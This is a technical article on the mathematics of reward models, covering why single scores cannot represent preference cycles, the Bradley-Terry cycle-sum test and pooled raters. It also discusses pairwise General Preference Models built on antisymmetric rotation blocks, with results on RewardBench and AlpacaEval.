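A large enough reward model can assign any numbers to a finite set of responses. But it assigns only one number to each response, and single numbers cannot represent every pattern of preferences. This limit applies to both two-tower scorers and joint encoders. Which patterns it excludes depends on whether the reward must match only the order of the responses or also the probability that raters choose one response over another.

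### Orderings

Suppose a judge can compare any two responses to a prompt, and the verdicts are transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A reward represents this ordering if one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it beats it. For finitely many responses, we can count how many others each one beats. For an endless list $y_1, y_2, \dots$, we can make each win count half as much as the one before:

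$$r(y) = \sum_{k\,:\;y \,\succ\, y_k} 2^{-k}.$$

If $y$ beats $y'$, then $y$ also beats everything that $y'$ beats, so the sum for $y$ is larger than the sum for $y'$ by at least the term for $y'$. Every text is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one list can contain all possible texts. A reward can therefore represent every transitive ordering of texts.

Lexicographic preference, which ranks items by one criterion and uses another only to break ties, is the classic example of an ordering that no single real-valued score can represent. A developer might want the safer response always to win, with helpfulness deciding only between equally safe responses. Suppose safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$ can each be any real number from 0 to 1. A reward $r(s,h)$ that represented this preference would have to rise from $r(s,0)$ to $r(s,1)$ at every safety level. The intervals between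 these values could not overlap for different $s$, because any response at a higher safety level beats every response at a lower one. Each interval contains a rational number, so every safety level would have its own rational number. This is impossible because there are uncountably many safety levels and only countably many rationals.

The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that this ordering has no utility function, the economists' name for such a score. He also proved, roughly, that every complete, transitive and continuous preference on an ordinary space of real vectors has a continuous utility function. Altabaa and Lafferty use this theorem in their result on attention. A preference is continuous if, whenever A beats B, everything close enough to A beats everything close enough to B. Lexicographic preference fails this condition because, when two responses both have safety 0.5, the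 more helpful one wins, but the slightest reduction in its safety makes it lose.

A utility function can represent an ordering exactly when some countable set of items is dense in that ordering (Varma, 1989, *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*). This means that whenever A beats B, some item in the set lies between them or ties with one of them. Texts meet this requirement because the set of all texts is countable.

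A reward that is a continuous function of safety and helpfulness cannot represent a preference that puts safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. Under this preference, a response with safety $s' > s$ and no helpfulness must beat one with safety $s$ and full helpfulness, so $r(s',0) > r(s,1)$. As $s'$ approaches $s$, continuity gives $r(s,0) \ge r(s,1)$, which contradicts the preference for the more helpful of two equally safe responses. The same argument holds if both features take only rational values, so countability doesn't help here.

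The steepness of a trained network's reward limits how small a safety difference can outweigh helpfulness. If full helpfulness adds 1 to the reward and the slope with respect to safety never exceeds 20, a fully helpful response scores higher than an unhelpful one that is safer by less than 0.05. Finite precision causes a similar problem. Five criteria with ten levels each, applied lexicographically, produce 100,000 different ranks. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so some responses with different ranks must get the same reward. A 32-bit number can represent the ranks for at most nine such criteria.

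### The cycle-sum test

Bradley-Terry training asks for more than the right order, because differences in reward also have to match the log-odds of raters' choices. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that a rater prefers response $i$ to response $j$, and let $a_{ij} = \log\big(p_{ij}/(1-p_{ij})\big)$. The model requires $a_{ij} = r_i - r_j$. Around a cycle, every reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

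$$a_{AB} + a_{BC} + a_{CA} = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) also proves the converse. If comparisons connect all the responses and the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, some reward fits all the probabilities exactly. We can find it by giving one response a reward of 0 and every other response the sum of the log-odds along any path from it to that one. Any two such paths from the same response form a cycle, so they give the same reward. If raters compare every pair, we need to check only cycles of three responses.

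Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. Each preference has odds of 2 to 1, so the log-odds around the cycle sum to $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$, whereas a Bradley-Terry model requires them to sum to 0. No reward can match even the direction of all three preferences. If the three pairs are compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts every choice at 50%.

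A consistent ranking can fail the test as well. For example, raters might prefer A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.9 and A to C with probability 0.6. A majority favours the higher-ranked response in each pair, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 put the responses in the right order. But the first two probabilities each require a reward gap of $\log 9 \approx 2.20$. The gap between A and C would then be 4.39, which implies that raters prefer A to C 98.8% of the time instead of 60%. The sum around the cycle is $\log 9 + \log 9 - \log 1.5 \approx 3.99$, nearly twice the sum for the genuine cycle. Bradley-Terry therefore assumes both that preferences are transitive and that their log-odds add up.

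There is a way of collecting data that always passes the test. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider a dataset that draws each chosen response from one distribution, $p_+$, and each rejected response independently from another, $p_-$. The data show $y$ beating $y'$ in proportion to $p_+(y)\,p_-(y')$, and the reverse in proportion to $p_+(y')\,p_-(y)$. Taking the logarithm of the ratio gives a difference of two rewards, with

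$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}.$$

They also prove that any preferences that fit Bradley-Terry could have come from such a dataset. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the reward measures quality. If a strong model writes all the chosen responses and a weak one writes all the rejected responses, the fitted reward measures which model probably wrote a text. A response that the strong model produces 20 times as often as the weak one has a reward of about 3, even if formatting is the only reason for the difference.

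### Pooled raters

Pooling the preferences of consistent raters can produce a cycle. Suppose three raters rank the responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the pooled probabilities are all 2/3, as in the example above. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the eighteenth century. Pooling consistent rankings can't make all three probabilities higher than 2/3, because each ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, and the probabilities therefore add up to at most 2.

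Pooling raters can also break the additive rule without creating a cycle. Suppose 90% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 10% rank them in reverse. A then beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 90% of the time. Under the additive rule, A would beat C more than 90% of the time.

Pooling raters with consistent rankings can't produce probabilities of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C. If 90% of raters prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, at least 80% hold both preferences, so at least 80% must prefer A to C. The same lower bound holds if each rater follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, because that model's choices have the same probabilities as rankings made after adding random noise to each reward. A value of 0.6 means that something changes from one comparison to the next, such as the criterion raters use or how closely they look.

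| Source of the preferences | A over B | B over C | A over C | Cycle sum | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters in a Condorcet cycle | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.08 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 90% hold one ranking, 10% its reverse | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.84, 0.84, 0.96 |
| Comparisons that differ in kind | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 3.99 | 0.68, 0.68, 0.82 |

The probability that a pool of raters produces a cycle depends on how their opinions vary. If raters rank three responses uniformly at random, the probability of a majority cycle levels off at about 8.8% as the pool grows, and if they mostly agree, it approaches zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a theorem by which a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool grows, but that can't hold for every kind of pool.

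### What comparisons leave open

Even when the log-odds pass the test, the comparisons determine each prompt's rewards only up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect which response to a prompt is best, but it can change which rewards are negative, so a rule that discards every response with a negative reward is unreliable.

Pooled comparisons also hide how much raters disagree. If half the raters rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pooled probability is 1/2. Raters who see no difference between the responses produce the same data. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a general version of this result, which is that identifying the different types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses.

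Many preference datasets contain only two responses per prompt. Such data have no cycles, so a model that could choose each response's reward separately could fit them perfectly. But a real reward model uses the same features to score every response, which links comparisons that have no response in common. Whether preferences appear to form a cycle therefore depends on which responses those features distinguish.

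### Richer features can expose cycles

Dong and her colleagues study this effect for rewards of the form $r(x,y) = g(\varphi(x,y))$, where $\varphi$ is a vector of features and $g$ can be any function. They assume that each rater follows their own Bradley-Terry model, and $\bar p$ is the probability of preferring one response to another, averaged over all raters. Several responses may have the same feature vector, so let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs of responses that have the same pair of feature vectors.

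For a single pair, the excess loss over a predictor that knows $\bar p$ exactly equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

with $p = \bar p$ and with $q = \sigma(\Delta r)$, the prediction from the difference in reward. Dong and colleagues insert $\tilde p$ between the two and obtain an exact split:

$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

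This works because $\log(\bar p/\sigma(\Delta r))$ is the sum of $\log(\bar p/\tilde p)$ and $\log(\tilde p/\sigma(\Delta r))$. The second logarithm in the sum depends only on the features, so averaging over pairs with the same features replaces its weight $\bar p$ with $\tilde p$. The embedding loss measures the preference information that the features discard, while the agreement cost measures how badly a single score fits the preferences that the features retain.

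Their example uses the cycle with probabilities of 2/3. The three responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that reads only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third. One of these beats the second response with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, so the average is 1/2 and the averaged preferences contain no cycle. A model that reads both features can distinguish all three responses, so it has to fit the whole cycle. The excess loss per comparison of two different responses is as follows.

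| Features used | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The second feature raises the agreement cost, but the total stays the same. More generally, adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable total, because $g$ can ignore the new features and compute any reward it could before. The agreement cost of the best reward can therefore rise by at most the amount that the embedding loss falls.

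#### The lower bound

Dong and colleagues also prove that the excess loss is at least

$$2e + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P_\delta, \qquad \ell_\delta = \log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}.$$

Here $e$ is the average of $(\bar p - \tilde p)^2$. The number $\bar P_\delta$ is the probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every preference has probability at least $1/2+\delta$, with each cycle weighted by the smallest value of $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$ among its pairs.

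The term $2e$ comes from Pinsker's inequality, $D(p\,\|\,q) \ge 2(p-q)^2$. The cycle term comes from comparing the differences in reward with the log-odds of $\tilde p$. The differences in reward sum to zero around a cycle, so the three errors must add up to the cycle sum, which is at least $3\ell_\delta$. The loss grows at least in proportion to the square of each error, and for a given sum of errors, the sum of their squares is smallest when the errors are equal. For the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, the bound gives 0.018 per comparison of different responses, about a third of the true value of 0.057.

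The same quantities also show why richer features tend to reveal cycles. A cycle in the raters' actual preferences with a margin of $2\delta$ remains visible with a margin of $\delta$ unless averaging has moved one of its probabilities by more than $\delta$. Averaging moves at most a fraction $e/\delta^2$ of all pairs that far, so $\bar P_\delta$ is at least a constant minus $3e/\delta^2$. If each new set of features keeps all the old distinctions, $e$ can only fall, so this lower bound can only rise, although the amount of visible cycling need not rise at every step.

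The main bound applies only to rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than $\tilde p$. This condition can exclude the best-fitting reward, although Dong and colleagues call it mild. In the pool where 90% hold one ranking and 10% the reverse, the best fit predicts 0.96 for A over C, more extreme than the pool's 0.90.

#### Experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbots

Dong and colleagues measured the two parts of the loss on synthetic preferences and on three real datasets, Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of conversations with chatbots). They used two pretrained sentence encoders to get features for the real data. For each number of dimensions, they grouped items with the same features and fitted one score per group by gradient descent.

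In every setting, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions and rose after that. When features are nested, as in the synthetic experiment, adding dimensions never raises the lowest achievable total, so this rise must come from how the scores were fitted rather than from the limits of a single score. The experiments therefore support splitting the total into these two parts more than they support a general rule that reward models should use fewer features.

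Dong and colleagues study repeated training, in which high-reward responses become more common after each round and the developer retrains the features and the reward. They prove that this process is not guaranteed to reduce either the embedding error or the frequency of cycles. In ten rounds on synthetic data, the total excess loss rose. They also show that the process can settle only where all responses still in use have the same reward. But in each round, their update multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model, which allows it to settle while rewards still differ.

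### Rankings that a fit can reverse

Pukdee and colleagues show that when preferences fail the cycle-sum test, Bradley-Terry training still converges to the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones. The measure of closeness is Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often raters compare each pair. The learned rewards therefore depend on which comparisons the developer collects as well as on what people prefer.

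Xing gives an example in which every majority is right but the fitted ranking is wrong. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true difference in reward multiplied by the attention raters give to that comparison, plus any default tendency to favour one side. Uneven attention distorts the reward, while equal attention only rescales it. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and raters have no default tendencies. The difference between B and C is easy to see, but A's advantages are hard to notice. With log-odds of 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, raters choose as follows.

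| Comparison | True difference in reward | Attention | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B has the highest reward even though A beats both alternatives. This is because Bradley-Terry training ranks the responses by Borda count here, and B wins 64% of its comparisons, against 60% for A. If raters compared A with B one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, A would come first. So a language model trained to maximise the reward would learn to write B or A depending on how the developer sampled the comparisons.

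Xing shows that for preferences close to 50%, fitting amounts to a least-squares projection. The projection splits the log-odds into a part that some reward can produce and a cyclic part that no reward can, then discards the cyclic part. The excess loss is about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part. For the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, this gives 0.060, close to the exact 0.057. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses the same split in a statistical model and estimates both parts. It also notes that for yes-or-no choices, a well-designed set of comparisons no longer guarantees that an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit recovers the non-cyclic part cleanly.

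Comparisons can mislead even when they pass the cycle test, because they record which option won but not by how much. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot policies, describes one policy that succeeds completely 70% of the time and otherwise fails, and another with an average score of 0.85. If the higher score wins each trial, the less reliable policy wins about 70% of the time, so Bradley-Terry wrongly ranks it first, and more data makes that ranking more certain.

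### How often preferences form cycles

Raheja and Pochhi write that people's preferences contain cycles, which arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. How often this happens is harder to establish, because few datasets include all three pairwise comparisons of the same three responses.

Xing tested for cycles among whole models, not individual responses, using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. After excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes. Random variation alone would produce 2.5% on average and exceed 3.5% only one time in twenty, so the cycles are probably real (p = 0.008).

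They are also small. A single score for each model loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correcting for random variation. It would lose 0.082 bits on the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, about 60 times the corrected figure. Averaging over many prompts could hide stronger cycles within individual prompts, but combining different prompts and voters can also create cycles that no individual has. The excess was largest for coding prompts.

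AI judges contradict themselves more visibly. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three language models as judges of long answers to questions. When a judge preferred A to B and B to C, it then preferred C to A 4.7% of the time for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge that flipped a coin would do so 50% of the time. These rates don't show how often the human raters in the same dataset form cycles, but they matter for reward models trained on AI verdicts.

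Some studies construct the preference cycles they use. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) takes responses from UltraFeedback, which have separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. It chooses three responses so that the first beats the second on one quality, the second beats the third on another, and the third beats the first on yet another. It then labels each pair using the quality on which the intended winner scores higher. Such data can show whether a model can learn cycles, but not how common cycles are.

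### Is a consistent score better than the raters?

A reward model should not necessarily reproduce a cycle in the data. In the constructed data, the cycle arises only because the criterion changes from pair to pair. A rater who judged every response by the same weighted sum of its qualities would produce no cycle. If raters change criteria without meaning to, a single score could represent their considered preferences better than their individual choices do. A single score also gives the language model a definite target, which a cycle does not, because every response in a cycle loses to another.

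At least some cycles in the preferences of language-model judges are errors. *ELSPR* (2025) removed training examples that made such judges produce cycles. In tests on five datasets from the AlpacaEval benchmark, judges trained on the remaining examples produced fewer cycles and agreed better with people.

In Xing's model, too, every rater has one consistent set of values, and cycles arise only from uneven attention. But the same model produces the reversed ranking of A and B, so Bradley-Terry can miss the consistent score even when one exists. A better fitting method doesn't solve the problem, because Xing proves that for any rewards, some pattern of attention and default tendencies reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. For example, raters might split evenly between two responses because the responses are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that the raters didn't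 notice.

More comparisons of the same kind can't separate these explanations. Even if the raters' level of attention is known, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows with the inverse square of attention. Halving attention therefore requires about four times as many labels, and no number is enough if raters pay no attention. Giving raters more time or better tools for checking answers could therefore help more than collecting more labels.

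This defence of a single score is weaker when a cycle comes from people with different values. In Condorcet's example, all three raters are consistent and none has made a mistake. Equal rewards for A, B and C would record none of their preferences, and any other rewards would favour some raters over others. A developer can keep a separate reward for each rater, as personalised reward models do, or use a preference model that scores two responses together and can represent the cycle.

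## Pairwise preference models built on antisymmetric products

A model can represent a preference cycle if it gives each response a vector instead of a single number and takes an inner product between the two responses. The Bradley-Terry model is already a special case of this design, as its two-dimensional form from earlier shows:

$$r - r' = \langle (r,\,1),\ (1,\,-r') \rangle,$$

and the second vector is $(r',1)$ turned clockwise by 90 degrees. Each response therefore needs only one vector, $(r,1)$. The table of scores between responses has rank 2 unless all the rewards are equal.

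In Bradley-Terry, the second coordinate is always 1. If response $i$ can have any vector $(a_i, b_i)$, the same product becomes

$$s(i,j) = a_ib_j - b_ia_j = b_ib_j\left(\frac{a_i}{b_i} - \frac{a_j}{b_j}\right),$$

where the last form requires $b_i$ and $b_j$ to be nonzero. This is a Bradley-Terry difference between the rewards $a/b$, multiplied by a factor for each response. Positive factors keep the preferences transitive, though the log-odds no longer have to add up. A negative factor reverses all of a response's results against responses with positive factors, and this makes cycles possible.

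If the vectors have lengths $L_i$ and $L_j$ and angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, the score equals $L_iL_j\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$. Response $i$ therefore beats $j$ when $j$'s vector is less than half a turn anticlockwise from $i$'s. Three vectors of length one, 120 degrees apart, each beat the next with a score of 0.866. Multiplying these scores by about 0.80 gives $\log 2$, which reproduces the cycle with probabilities of 2/3.

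### The General Preference Model

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* uses several such products at once. Its General Preference Model scores a pair of responses in four steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt with one response, and an added output layer turns its final hidden vector into $2k$ numbers. These form $k$ pairs of coordinates, or blocks.
2. The model divides this vector by its length, so that every response has a vector of length one.
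3. Another added layer, which uses only the prompt $x$, produces a scale $\lambda_l(x) \ge 0$ for each block.
4. The score is the weighted sum of the blocks' products,

$$s(i,j) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_{il}b_{jl} - b_{il}a_{jl}\big).$$

Dividing the score by a constant, 0.1 in the experiments, gives the log-odds that a judge prefers response $i$. Training uses the same kind of loss as Bradley-Terry. Comparing $K$ responses takes only $K$ passes through the language model. The scales let the model weight blocks differently for a factual question and a request for a poem, but training does not force any block to correspond to a recognisable quality.

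With enough blocks and vectors of any length, this product can reproduce every antisymmetric table $P$ of scores between $n$ responses. The proof uses $n$ blocks. In block $l$, response $i$ has first coordinate $a_{il}$, which is 1 if $l = i$ and 0 otherwise, and second coordinate $b_{il} = \tfrac12 P_{li}$. The products $a_{il}b_{jl}$ add up to $\tfrac12 P_{ij}$, since only block $i$ contributes. Likewise, the products $b_{il}a_{jl}$ add up to $\tfrac12 P_{ji}$, which is $-\tfrac12 P_{ij}$. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives $P_{ij}$.

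Half as many blocks as responses are enough. An antisymmetric table always has even rank, and a table of rank $2m$ splits into $m$ rotation blocks. Fewer would not be enough, because each block adds at most 2 to the rank. Ten responses therefore need at most five blocks.

### Vectors of length one

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes Bradley-Terry as a special case of its model with one block. That is true if vectors can have any length, but the implemented model rescales them to length one, which makes the one-block score $\lambda\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$. In Bradley-Terry, the score of $i$ over $k$ is the score of $i$ over $j$ plus the score of $j$ over $k$, which generally isn't true of the sine score.

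Suppose three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles between neighbouring responses, we need $\lambda\sin\alpha = \lambda\sin\beta = 1$ and $\lambda\sin(\alpha+\beta) = 2$. But

$$\lambda\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \lambda\sin\alpha\cos\beta + \lambda\cos\alpha\sin\beta = \cos\beta + \cos\alpha,$$

which equals 2 only if both angles are zero, and then both sines are zero too. One block of unit vectors therefore cannot reproduce these rewards exactly. It can come arbitrarily close by using small angles and a large scale. With angles of $-r/\lambda$, a reward gap of 4 becomes 3.89 when $\lambda = 10$ and 3.999 when $\lambda = 100$.

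A second block removes the problem. The first block holds $(\varepsilon r, \varepsilon)$ and the second holds $(\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^2r^2},\,0)$. The vector has length one, and the second block always contributes zero because its second coordinate is zero for every response. The score is then $\lambda_1\varepsilon^2(r_i - r_j)$, which is the Bradley-Terry difference when $\lambda_1 = 1/\varepsilon^2$. For rewards between −5 and 5, a scale of 26 is enough. The construction also works when all blocks share one scale, as in the simplified General Preference Model with 16 dimensions used in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026).

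One block of unit vectors can also fit some consistent rankings that Bradley-Terry cannot. In the earlier example, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.9 and A beats C with probability 0.6. Angles of 0, 84.7 and 169.4 degrees for A, B and C, with a scale of 2.21, give all three probabilities. A beats C with a probability of only 0.6 because the sine is small again for angles close to 180 degrees.

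In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, the effect of scaling vectors to unit length depended on the language model. With prompt-dependent scales, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by 0.6 to 1.6 points. It lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's score at three of the four vector dimensions tried.

### Tests on cycles and on ordinary preferences

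*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tested the General Preference Model on four datasets of constructed cycles, with 216 to 363 examples each. As in the later dataset built from UltraFeedback, a different quality decides each comparison. The model correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in every dataset, while Bradley-Terry predicted 50.0% to 62.9%.

A single score can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so its accuracy cannot exceed 66.7%. A random ranking matches one or two of them, for an average of 50%. Bradley-Terry therefore came close to the best possible result for a single score in three of the datasets. The test responses came from the training data, so the General Preference Model's 100% accuracy shows that it can fit cycles, but not how well it predicts new ones.

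*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) models cycles in language models' choices differently, by treating the choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings, each with its own Bradley-Terry rewards. Like a pool of consistent raters, such a mixture cannot give all three preferences in a cycle a probability above 2/3. A rotation block has no such limit, so it can also fit the constructed datasets, where the labels make every preference in the cycle certain.

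On ordinary preferences, the advantage over Bradley-Terry is less clear. The table below gives average accuracy on RewardBench, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, and on its harder successor RewardBench 2, from *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. The 2B models start from Gemma-2B-it and the 8B models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Model | RewardBench, 2B | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench 2, 2B | RewardBench 2, 8B |
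|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.85 | 90.56 | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| One block | 80.33 | 91.37 | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| Two blocks | 80.43 | 91.60 | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Three blocks | 82.29 | 91.86 | – | – |
| Four blocks | 81.00 | 91.90 | – | – |

RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, so a single reward could get every comparison right. The gains on this benchmark must therefore come from how the models learn and generalise, not from an ability to represent cycles. Most of the improvement also appears with only one block. On RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses, the two designs differ by less than a point in either direction.

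#### Longer answers

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also used the preference models to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each of three rounds, the language model wrote several responses to each prompt, and training raised the probability of those that did well on average against the others. SPPO measures this by averaging the probabilities of winning, while the paper's method, General Preference Optimization (GPO), averages the scores.

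AlpacaEval 2.0 then measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a reference model. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. In each cell below, the first number is for training with Bradley-Terry and the second for training with the General Preference Model, both after the third round.

| Preference model and method | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length in tokens |
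|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12 → 45.61 | 40.01 → 36.06 | 2,136 → 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20 → 48.25 | 42.21 → 37.74 | 2,151 → 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92 → 41.64 | 42.55 → 39.45 | 1,948 → 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56 → 41.54 | 40.37 → 38.98 | 1,969 → 3,249 |

The General Preference Model gave a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate in all four settings. The paper suggests that the model's vectors may better capture the value of comprehensive answers. The length-controlled results are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that training made answers longer without making them better. With training adjusted for length, the length-controlled win rates after one round were almost equal, at 45.55% and 45.51%.

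### Keeping the blocks separate during training

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) changes how training uses the preference model's output. The language model writes eight responses to a prompt. For each block, the method averages each response's score against the other seven, then rescales these averages to have mean zero and the same spread in every block. It then adds up the blocks, weighted by the prompt's scales. Rescaling first prevents a block with large scores, such as one that mostly tracks length, from outweighing the others.

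The method also monitors each block's share of the variation between responses. If the shares move too far from their starting values, it lowers the weight of the blocks whose shares have grown and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the original language model.

With an 8B preference model, this training reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with answers averaging 1,600 tokens. The same kind of reinforcement learning with a Bradley-Terry reward reached 41.92%, with answers averaging 1,893 tokens. Both results are from the third pass over the prompts, and the Bradley-Terry run had peaked earlier. With a single block, the new method reached 44.21%, so most of the gain depends on having several blocks. Rescaling all blocks together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about 4 points and raised the average length to 2,104 tokens. Switching off the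 monitor lowered the win rate by 3.67 points by the third pass and 8.65 by the fifth.

These gains don't show that cycles matter. Within a block, a response's average score against the group is proportional to the inner product of the response's vector with a rotated copy of the group's mean vector. So each block ranks the group in an ordinary way, by a single number, although the direction of that ranking can change with the group. If the vectors were spread evenly around a circle, as in a perfect cycle, their mean would be zero and every response would get the same average score.

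The paper also proves that a response that gains in one block gets a lower total if its weighted losses in the other blocks exceed that gain. A single reward equal to that weighted sum would have the same property. A Bradley-Terry baseline with several separately rescaled rewards would help show how much the rotation itself contributes. The experiments used one starting language model, one preference dataset, one set of training prompts and automated judges.

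### What one block can order

In *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) study which patterns of winners a model with a given number of dimensions can produce. A tournament records the winner of every pair but not the strength of the preference, so this is the antisymmetric counterpart of the sign rank problem. They prove that one block can produce all locally transitive tournaments and no others. A tournament is locally transitive if, for every response, the responses it beats can be ranked consistently among themselves, and so can the responses that beat it.

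One half of the proof is geometric. All the responses that $i$ beats lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so their anticlockwise order is an ordinary ranking. The same argument works clockwise for the responses that beat $i$.

The other half of the argument starts with a locally transitive tournament and any response $i$, then reverses every result between the responses that $i$ beats and the rest, including $i$. Rajkumar and colleagues show that this removes all cycles, so Bradley-Terry vectors $(r,1)$ can represent the new tournament. Negating the vectors of the responses that $i$ originally beat then restores the original results.

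#### A dominant response above a cycle

The smallest pattern that one block cannot represent has four responses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and D beats all three. D might be a correct answer and the others wrong answers with different faults. The responses that D beats form a cycle, so this tournament is not locally transitive.

We can also see the conflict directly. Any three vectors in the plane satisfy

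$$s(B,C)\,v_A + s(C,A)\,v_B + s(A,B)\,v_C = 0.$$

Scoring D against both sides gives

$$s(B,C)\,s(D,A) + s(C,A)\,s(D,B) + s(A,B)\,s(D,C) = 0.$$

The cycle makes the first factor in each term positive, so D's three scores cannot be all positive or all negative. This means D cannot beat all three responses or lose to all three. If the preferences in the cycle are equally strong, D's scores add up to zero, so if D beats two of the responses, it must lose to the third by its combined lead over the other two.

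Two blocks are enough to represent a cycle among A, B and C with D preferred to all three. The first block represents the cycle, with D at (0, 0). The second has A, B and C at (0, 1) and D at (1, 1), so it gives a score of zero for each comparison within the cycle and 1 for D against each of the others.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* makes this arrangement part of the design. Its Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward difference to the rotation blocks:

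$$s(i,j) = r_i - r_j + \mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{v}_j.$$

The reward difference is a rotation block with its second coordinate fixed at 1, so this model is still a General Preference Model, but with restricted vectors. A high enough reward puts D above any cycle. On synthetic data with this four-response pattern, the General Preference Model with one block failed to learn the cycle, as the theory predicts. The hybrid model learned faster and ended with higher accuracy than the General Preference Model with two blocks.

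On RewardBench 2, the hybrid with one rotation block scored 57.63% at the smaller size and 70.95% at the larger, which is 1.23 and 0.85 points above the best alternatives. The rotation block is meant for cycles, but it also contributes to the overall ranking unless the response vectors average to zero. In one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so part of the overall ranking was in that block.

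The ordinary reward also seems more useful than the cyclic part early in training. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trained a language model for three rounds with different weights on the two. Starting with all the weight on the reward gave a length-controlled win rate of 41.90%, compared with 40.62% for constant weights and 38.66% for starting with all the weight on the cyclic part.

The paper also argues that, for any fixed number of blocks, there is some cycle that the model cannot represent together with a dominant response. But its proof assumes that the cycle's vectors are fixed in advance and identical in every block. If the vectors could be chosen freely, one block could represent that cycle and another could represent the dominant response.

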